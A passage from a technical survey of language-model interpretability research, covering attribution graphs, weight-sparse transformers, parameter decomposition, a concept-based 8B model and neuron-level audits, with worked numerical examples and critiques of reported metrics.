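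The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this effect. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that self-repair, which also occurs in GPT-2 small, explains the difference.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct. Moving these features from one option to another changed Haiku's choice. The graph traces the "correct answer" features partly to features for 1945 as the end of World War II, so it covers earlier steps than the account of Chinchilla, which mostly started after the model had determined the answer.

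This version has its own drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream because their other options led to larger errors. This makes the contributions through MLPs nonlinear, so they may be harder to interpret or apply only to the prompt under study. A head's attention to one word also depends on how other words score. The method explains the score for "Sally", but researchers still have to investigate by hand why other words scored lower.

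Others have tried different solutions. The research group OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs with more readable units, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate the resulting graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining a model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, which makes the graphs easier to analyse.

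### Whether the replacement works the same way

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP's output perfectly on ordinary text and still calculate it differently. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, so they tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions.

The first test was to ablate every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measure how later features changed. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which, at least over the short range of layers in this test.

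A broader test made the same change to the original model and to its corrected copy, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer on, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The predicted size of an effect could be far off even when its direction was roughly right. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more faithful account of the mechanism.

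Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs simpler, but this may also make them less faithful to the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version merges the chain into features in the first layer, and the mutual strengthening disappears. If the model does compute the answer through the steps in the longer graph, the shorter one is easier to read but misrepresents the computation.

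In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues make the related criticism that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small networks that add modulo 113. Attribution graphs show a collection of memorised sums instead. *Circuit Tracing* argued that the two accounts largely agree, because the features correspond to more and less precise versions of the same method. It also noted that some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

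Both accounts may predict the answer to 36 + 59 equally well, but they differ in how much they explain about addition in general. The joint report calls the graphs "execution traces" because they show how a model computes one sum, not directly how it computes x + y. A helix describes all the sums at once, so it is the simpler explanation if it is accurate. Barez and colleagues describe one attempt to recover such structure by replacing an MLP with a few learned operations, such as rotations, instead of a list of features.

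### Replications on open models

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Replications have mostly used small models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made replication easier by releasing a library for popular open models.

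The joint report found the same two routes in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as in Haiku. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", one route activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, while the other went directly from Dallas to Austin. This suggests that the result isn't specific to Haiku or to Anthropic's transcoder, though Anthropic's researchers contributed to the report.

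Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version of the method and applied it to a task that earlier research had explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. Some features were sensible rules of thumb, such as one that promoted larger numbers when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The resulting explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one, mainly because many features were active only for a narrow range of years. The joint report attributes this to the way training rewards sparse features, so the method may have influenced the explanation as much as the model did.

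The joint report also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than ordinary ones, though not dramatically. Further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but it didn't increase the share of influence that researchers could trace back to the prompt. According to the report, many cases have too many error terms for researchers to follow the important circuits.

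### Labelling graphs automatically

Grouping features by hand is slow and subjective. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Two projects in 2026 made progress on this step.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what activates them and what they affect. A language model then describes each group, and ADAG scores how well the description predicts the group's role. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ADAG found groups responsible for a jailbreak that made the model give harmful advice, and the researchers could steer the model with these groups.

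*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, giving a language model the feature descriptions and asking it to sort them into groups. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. This is broader evidence for that step than a few examples chosen by hand, but the researchers knew what the step should be, and a grouping is harder to check when nobody knows the right answer.

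Patel and colleagues also automatically labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. Automation on this scale could show how often the method works on ordinary text, for which Anthropic gives only an estimate of "about a quarter". But better labels can't recover what is missing from the graphs, such as the computation hidden in the error terms.

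## Language models built or rewritten to be readable

An attribution graph explains a model through an approximation, and whatever the approximation misses ends up in an error term. Researchers can avoid this by training a model whose own parts are easy to read, or by splitting the weights of an existing model into simpler pieces. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small language models in which almost all weights are zero, then explained three of the models' behaviours in terms of single neurons and connections.

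### Training with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these dimensions channels. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron is connected to only a few channels, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons and channels.

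Their models learn to predict Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Adjust all the weights to lower the next-token loss, including those that are currently zero.
2. In every weight matrix, keep a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.90, −0.05, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. If the adjustment changes them to 0.90, −0.03, 0.04 and 0.01, the second weight is set to zero and the third is kept, so the model can still change its connections during training.

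The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also limit activations, typically keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network. They leave one table dense, and it adjusts the scores for the next token according to which tokens tend to follow the current one. This table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

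### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The units of these circuits, called nodes, are very small. Each is a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. By contrast, the circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small uses whole attention heads as units and leaves all the MLPs running.

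The algorithm replaces every node outside the circuit with its average value over the training text. This is a stricter test than using the average over the task's prompts. Suppose a channel has the value 6 inside a string and averages 0.2 over all code. If every prompt in the task ends inside a string, the task average is 6, so the ablated channel still carries the information that a string is open. The average over all code removes that information, so if the model needs it, the circuit must include the nodes that compute it.

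Gao and colleagues make a similar argument against activation patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model must determine whether a variable contains a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the nodes that copy the name. In early experiments, patching gave good scores more easily, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

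They also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task dropped severely, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a test that Gao and colleagues say is ultimately necessary for full confidence. In early results, replacing the nodes outside a circuit with their values on random text was a much harder test than replacing them with their averages. Causal scrubbing also requires that activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. To test something close to this, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take only two values, roughly "on" and "off". This often worked, but not for every task. It generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, but circuits were smaller in models with fewer, so which models count as more readable depends partly on the measure.

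### How the model closes a string

The simplest of the three circuits predicts which quotation mark closes a string. The model should predict a double quotation mark after `print("hello` and a single one after `print('hello`. In both cases, the opening parenthesis and quotation mark form one token.

| Part of the circuit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Represents the opening token |
| "Quote detector" neuron | Is positive for both kinds of opening quote |
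| "Quote type" neuron | Is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| Key of a later attention head | Reads the quote detector, so the last token attends to the opening quote |
| Value of the same head | Reads the quote type and carries it to the last token |
| Output | Favours a double quote if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative |

In a hypothetical example, the last token gives the opening quote 95% of its attention. If the quote type is encoded as +2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one, and the values elsewhere are zero, the head outputs 0.95 × ±2 = ±1.9, and the sign determines the answer.

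The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues say it includes every detail needed to do the task almost perfectly, and they are confident that the model closes strings this way on the task's prompts.

The explanation is less exact on ordinary code. For example, it treats the head's query as constant. When the researchers fixed the query over the whole training text, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the head's output. They reasonably call the 0.000026 increase small, but the simplification recovers only 82% of the loss on the usual scale, where zeroing the head is 0% and leaving it unchanged is 100%.

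They also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, even on ordinary code. They chose this example for its clarity and say that other nodes are less clear. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the head's key and value. The explanation therefore doesn't cover most of their connections, though a person could check all 41.

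### Predicting the model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head uses the average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested, and makes two closing brackets more likely if the average is above a threshold.

An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, which suggests how to fool the model. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens averages 0.05, and a nested list with two averages 0.10. If the nested list grows to 50 tokens, its average falls to 0.04, so it looks flat. The intact model makes this mistake on long lists. It also mistakes a flat list for a nested one when a comment before the list contains extra opening brackets.

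This is better evidence than a low task loss because the researchers used the explanation to predict errors on new inputs. After Redwood's work on causal scrubbing, Shlegeris had proposed judging explanations in a similar way. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. To get a short description, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. In one case, they replaced a later layer's contribution to a channel with a multiple of an earlier layer's. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed it. The 6 channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without prompts made for the task.

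The last circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head attends to that copy and retrieves the type. This resembles the two-head induction circuit, except that it retrieves a type instead of the next token.

The researchers picked all three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They included the other 17 tasks in the statistics on circuit size but didn't write explanations for them.

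### What sparse weights cost

At equal loss on the training text, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Gao and colleagues also studied how capability and circuit size change together:

| Change to a sparse model | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
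| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row shows the benefit of scale. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more ways to arrange them, and each neuron needs fewer of them. But the researchers have had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

Compute is another obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips do most of their work in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think even specialised hardware couldn't close the gap.

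On Greenblatt's training-compute scale, a sparse model performs as well as a dense model trained with roughly 0.1% to 1% as much compute. The autoencoder on GPT-4 scored about 10%, but it covered only one layer and explained far less of that layer's computation. The OpenAI team therefore doesn't expect anyone to train frontier models this way. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and using them to learn what to look for in dense ones.

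Larger models may also have circuits too large to draw. In a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more parts than the circuit for strings. The paper acknowledges that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits even under optimistic assumptions, and that automated tools may be needed to interpret them. It also acknowledges that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

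### Parts that nobody chose

A circuit found for a hand-written task provides little evidence about the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues describe randomly selected nodes as only "somewhat interpretable", a much weaker claim than those they make about their best circuits. Their training method may make random nodes look less interpretable, because it forces every neuron to keep a few connections, even if the neuron isn't useful. But they also report that, in harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

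*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up on this by examining single weights. The same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so its role in one task may not hold in general. An automated pipeline uses a language model to explain weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference abstract on the same question, describes the pipeline as an attempt to understand weights on the full training distribution.

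The pipeline could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but not in dense models such as Pythia-70m. This extends coverage beyond the 20 tasks. However, explaining weights one at a time does not explain how thousands of them work together. Weights at zero also count as trivially explained, so the share of all weights with an explanation can be very high even if many nonzero weights have none.

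### Bridges to a dense model

To apply this work to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with "bridges". Before every attention layer and every MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back.

Even if activations translate accurately between the two models at one layer, the models could use them differently in the next. So the researchers also run hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. They train the sparse model so that these hybrids make nearly the same predictions as the dense model. Ideally they would train on every possible mix of sparse and dense layers, but they use only hybrids that cross once.

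They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They calculated how the channel would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted, translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then gave the single quotation mark a much higher probability.

The other test used a channel that indicates whether a line begins with a word such as `if` or `while` and so should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, so a new line should follow. Changing the channel to its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

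This evidence comes from two changes to two channels, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. It shows that directions from the sparse model can steer the dense one, but not that the dense model computes them with the same circuit. A dense model could store the type of quotation mark in the same translated direction but use a much messier set of neurons to write it there.

The researchers also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as deception or refusals. This would need much less compute than covering all of a frontier model's behaviour, but it would not explain the whole model.

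### Splitting the weights of a trained model

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an already trained language model into components, each of which should carry out one small part of the computation. Sparse autoencoders instead split activations, which are the results of the computation. Goodfire, which now does much of the work on parameter decomposition, argues that people need to understand the computations themselves.

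*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced parameter decomposition in January 2025, and its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), both aim for simple components that add up to the model's original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The second paper uses "faithfulness" to mean that the components add up to the original weights.

All three are necessary. A single component that contains the entire network adds up to the original weights, and every input needs only one component, but nobody has learned anything. Without the requirement to use few components, there are endless equally good ways to split the weights. Take a matrix that doubles its first input and triples its second:

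| Way to split the matrix | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| A | [2 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 0 3] |
| B | [1 1.5; 1 1.5] | [1 −1.5; −1 1.5] |

Semicolons separate the rows. Both splits add up to [2 0; 0 3], and all four components are equally simple in that each is one column multiplied by one row. For the input (1, 0), split A needs only its first component, which gives the correct output of (2, 0). Split B needs both of its components, because they give (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the inputs are usually nonzero in only one place, split A is the better account of what the matrix does, so the choice depends on the data as well as the weights. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), ordinary ways of factorising a matrix can satisfy the first aim but don't produce components that are minimal and simple.

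The attribution-based method from that paper estimates how much each component matters for an input. It adds up the most important ones, runs the model with only those, and trains the components so that the output stays the same. A separate penalty keeps each component simple. The stochastic method has the same aims but tests the split by removing random amounts of the components that supposedly don't matter for an input.

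A component that covers the whole network takes up as much memory as the network, so a thousand of them would need a thousand times the memory. Later work starts with smaller pieces, called subcomponents, each belonging to one weight matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent made from one column and one row needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A clustering method then combines subcomponents into full components.

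*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a small language model. The model has 67 million parameters, according to *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project that reused the paper's results. It is about half the size of GPT-2 small and seems to be the largest language model anyone had decomposed this way by October 2026.

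The new method can split attention layers, which sparse autoencoders and transcoders have handled poorly. Braun and colleagues also built attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes and interpreted parts of them. Their post announcing the work calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but this remains a prediction because nobody has yet decomposed such a model.

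The hackathon project gives slight evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something real. The aim was to change the model's behaviour by training only selected subcomponents, and training a single one whose description mentioned only German gave better results than the earlier selection. This is an exploratory case with one model, but an edit with a predictable effect is a better test of a description than a list of examples that fit it.

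Parameter decomposition leaves no error term in the weights, because the components add up to the original weights. But this doesn't show that each component has a meaning a person can describe. Goodfire lists decomposition as the first of three steps, followed by describing what the components do and testing those descriptions. For language models, researchers have done much more decomposition than describing or testing.

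### An 8-billion-parameter model with named concepts

Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is far larger than any of these models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call it inherently interpretable because they built readable concepts into its training. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next token.

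The researchers first built an automatic system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, such as a topic or a tone of voice. They then added a concept module between the last layer of the transformer and the output. If h is the residual stream's final vector at some position, the module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a sum of directions for about three times as many concepts without labels, and ε is the residual, or whatever remains. The score for a token y is then

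score(y) = k · w_y + u · w_y + ε · w_y

where w_y contains the output weights for that token. In the later stages of training, each position uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts. A user can see exactly how much each active concept adds to a token's score, and can raise or lower a concept to steer the text.

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this calculation is exact. The parts would add up to h however badly the concepts fitted, because ε is h − k − u. The error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee a perfect match in the same way. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the score comes from concepts with accurate names.

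### What the concepts cost

The scaling experiments compare smaller models with and without a concept module, across a thousandfold range of training compute. According to Madsen and colleagues, the module shifts the scaling curve by a small, fixed amount, and the performance penalty doesn't grow with model size.

In the fitted curves, loss scales as compute to the power −0.060 for ordinary next-token models and −0.070 for models with concepts. A thousandfold increase in compute would therefore cut loss by 34% without concepts and 38% with them. If these trends held, the model with concepts would eventually reach the lower loss. The researchers think that the smallest models exaggerate this trend because the fixed list of concepts is a larger burden for them. The concept module contains about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The fits therefore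 give no sign that the penalty for using concepts grows with compute, but they don't establish how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

Steerling-8B reached a loss of 2.72, compared with a prediction of 2.61. The researchers made that prediction from smaller models that also had the concepts, so the gap of 0.11 measures the error in their prediction, not how much the concepts raised the loss.

Comparisons with other companies' models don't isolate the effect of readability on performance either. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute and on different data, so a lower score could come from the compute, the data or the readable design.

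The researchers kept the residual, which is a more direct sign that making the model readable reduces its capability. Removing the residual would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but this reduced capability too much in a comparison they ran beforehand. The model therefore seems to need information that its concepts don't contain.

### What the concept scores measure

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability. All four improved with compute in their smaller models.

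| Measure | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the score from concepts | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Match between a concept's name and its top tokens (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The share in the top row includes unlabelled concepts. If labelled concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, unlabelled ones 7 and the residual 1, the measure is 8/9, or 89%, although labelled concepts account for only 11%. The measure also ignores signs. If labelled concepts add 5, unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the total equals the residual. These invented examples show why 89% doesn't mean that a person can read 89% of a prediction.

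The detection error is an average over all the labelled concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained 10 of 33,000 concepts, always guessing the same tiny probability for every concept would give an error of about 0.003. An error of 0.002 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

The labelled and unlabelled concepts overlapped more after instruction tuning. A labelled concept can also contain information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also represents gender. The calculation would still show how much that concept affects the output, but its name would mislead the user.

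To measure the match in the last row, a language model compares each concept's name with the tokens the concept promotes most. This checks the concept's effect on the output, but not whether the model being studied activates the concept for the right reasons.

None of the four measures explains how the transformer determines which concepts to activate. This happens in its layers, which contain about 96% of the parameters and remain as opaque as in an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim "total mechanistic transparency". Their method is closest to the part of the Chinchilla study that calculated each component's direct contribution to the answer. It describes the last step of the computation in more detail, but not the earlier steps.

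Steering shows the same limit. At the end of pretraining, the researchers added a concept's direction to the transformer's later layers. For about a third of the concepts they tried, the concept module didn't respond at any strength. They attribute this to training that hadn't included such changes, and added short training phases in which the model learned to respond. Steering then improved, but its combined score for relevance and fluency (1.15 out of 2) was about the same as the earlier version's score when the researchers named the concept in the prompt. The earlier failures suggest that a transformer's layers need not use a concept's direction the way the output does.

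### Whether readable models resemble ordinary ones

People could use Steerling-8B in place of other models, so it can be useful without resembling them. A weight-sparse transformer is too inefficient to be used that way. It is mainly useful as a stand-in for studying dense models, so its value depends on whether they work in a similar way.

Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. This is some evidence that sparse and dense models work in similar ways internally, but it compares only their behaviour, and two models can both predict a token poorly because the text itself is unpredictable there.

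The long lists that caused errors in dense models are better evidence, because the researchers derived the attack from the sparse model's mechanism. A longer list probably wouldn't cause these errors in a dense model that counted brackets exactly. However, other mechanisms could also get worse with length, and this is only one task. The bridges test the resemblance more directly, but training pushed the two models to match, so they show that a sparse model can learn to imitate a dense one. They don't show that independently trained models arrive at the same circuits.

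Results from small networks suggest that sparse and dense models may learn different algorithms. In modular addition, holding the attention fixed may have been enough to change the algorithm, and copies of GPT-2 small with different random seeds needed different numbers of heads for the two-name task. Zeroing 999 of every 1,000 weights is a much larger change than either. It also discourages superposition, which may be what makes dense models hard to understand. A dense model might compute the same things as a sparse one but mix them together, or it might rely on overlapping features in ways that no sparse model would.

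The result on single weights is consistent with both possibilities. The weights of dense models are mostly hard to explain one at a time, but a readable algorithm could still be spread across many of them. Parameter decomposition is supposed to find such algorithms directly in the dense model, without a stand-in. If it recovered the circuits for strings and brackets from dense models trained on the same code, the case for using sparse models as guides would be much stronger.

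## Single neurons in Qwen3-32B and other large models

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both rest on the assumption that researchers have to break a dense model into better pieces before they can interpret it. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a model's own neurons are mostly interpretable as they are. He treated each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function. If he is right, large models are much easier to explain than the other cases suggest.

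### The 2023 scores for GPT-2 XL

Cammarata had worked on the same question at OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They automated the work in three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 passages in which a neuron is strongly active, with its activation at every token, and ask for a short description.
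2. Give a language model only the description and some other passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Score the description by how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

A perfect description scores 1, and one with no predictive value scores about 0. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a description that scored above 0.7, the score at which a description accounts for about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). Half of the test passages were ones where the neuron was especially active. On random passages alone, 732 neurons (0.2%) had a description that scored above 0.7. Cammarata therefore calls 1.7% the result of the project's most generous measure.

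A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find one. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Leike, Wu and colleagues reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. They also warned that even a high-scoring description captures only a correlation, so it could fail on unfamiliar text.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions more strictly. It checked whether each neuron is active on all the texts its description covers and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles the described concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect.

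### One concept that branches out

The usual explanation for such results was superposition, in which a network represents unrelated features in the same neurons because it has too few neurons. Cammarata helped propose this, but now thinks that most neurons that look mixed began with one concept and branched out during training, which he calls "recursive generalization". For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another was mostly active on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words too.

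If a neuron's meanings are related, researchers can follow the connection from one to the next, but if the network has combined them arbitrarily, knowing one meaning doesn't help them find the others.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons was a standard example of arbitrary mixing because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that both have a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

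He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were. Neurons in smaller versions were also readable but represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons made the original unreadable. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more.

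The main figures for language models come from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B by Goodfire. In these audits, 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In some smaller samples he studied more closely, about 97% weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

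Cammarata warns against relying too much on any of these numbers, because they depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, which an auditor could reasonably count as one job or several.

People who look hard enough for a common theme may also find one in unrelated passages. A useful control would combine the top passages of two randomly chosen neurons and measure how often auditors still report a single job. If they often did, a figure of 90% would be weak evidence that most neurons have a single job.

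### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The two percentages answer different questions:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Requirement | Predicted activations correlate above 0.7 with real ones | Auditors judge that the pole has one main job |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Newer AI tools |
| Scope | All 307,200 neurons | Preliminary audits |

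Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL is the closest thing to a direct comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a sample of that size. Most of the rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore appears even when the model stays the same, so it must come from better tools, a more lenient requirement, or both.

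The standard for counting a neuron as readable can by itself make a large difference to the results. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier test in which a person only had to find a clear hypothesis for a neuron quickly, and 35% of neurons in ordinary models passed. Anthropic later used a stricter rubric on a one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

Counting poles also makes a model's neurons look more specialized than counting whole neurons does. If one pole of a neuron responds to ski resorts and the other to tax law, an auditor would record two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. This hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons can't become strongly negative.

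### Removing the weak activations

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly check the 90% figure. That model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time (The Decoder, *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*).

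Its neurons are of a type called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the same input:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the input to the MLP, and g and u are two sets of learned weights. The first factor acts as a gate, which is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative and close to g · x when g · x is strongly positive. The neuron then adds a fixed direction, multiplied by a, to the residual stream.

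Suppose g · x is 3, so the gate factor is about 2.86. If u · x is 2, the activation is 5.7, and if u · x is −2, it is −5.7. These two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions. If g · x is −1, the gate factor is only −0.27, and a u · x of −2 then gives a weak positive activation of 0.54.

Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

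Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest, but it may not be small on Greenblatt's scale. If the loss were 2.0, a 2.9% increase would bring it to 2.058. On the invented training curve used earlier to illustrate his proposal, that corresponds to a model trained with about a third of the compute. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations like the one in the example. This suggests that some weak activations matter more for reasoning than the average loss indicates.

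### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

Tigges and colleagues don't judge a neuron only by whether the texts that activate it look alike. They ask whether it does the same job in the model each time:

1. Collect cases in which the neuron is strongly active.
2. For each case, trace which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons used its output. These connections form a subcircuit.
3. Group similar subcircuits. Each group is a "mode" of the neuron.
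4. Have an AI agent run experiments on the neuron and describe what it does.

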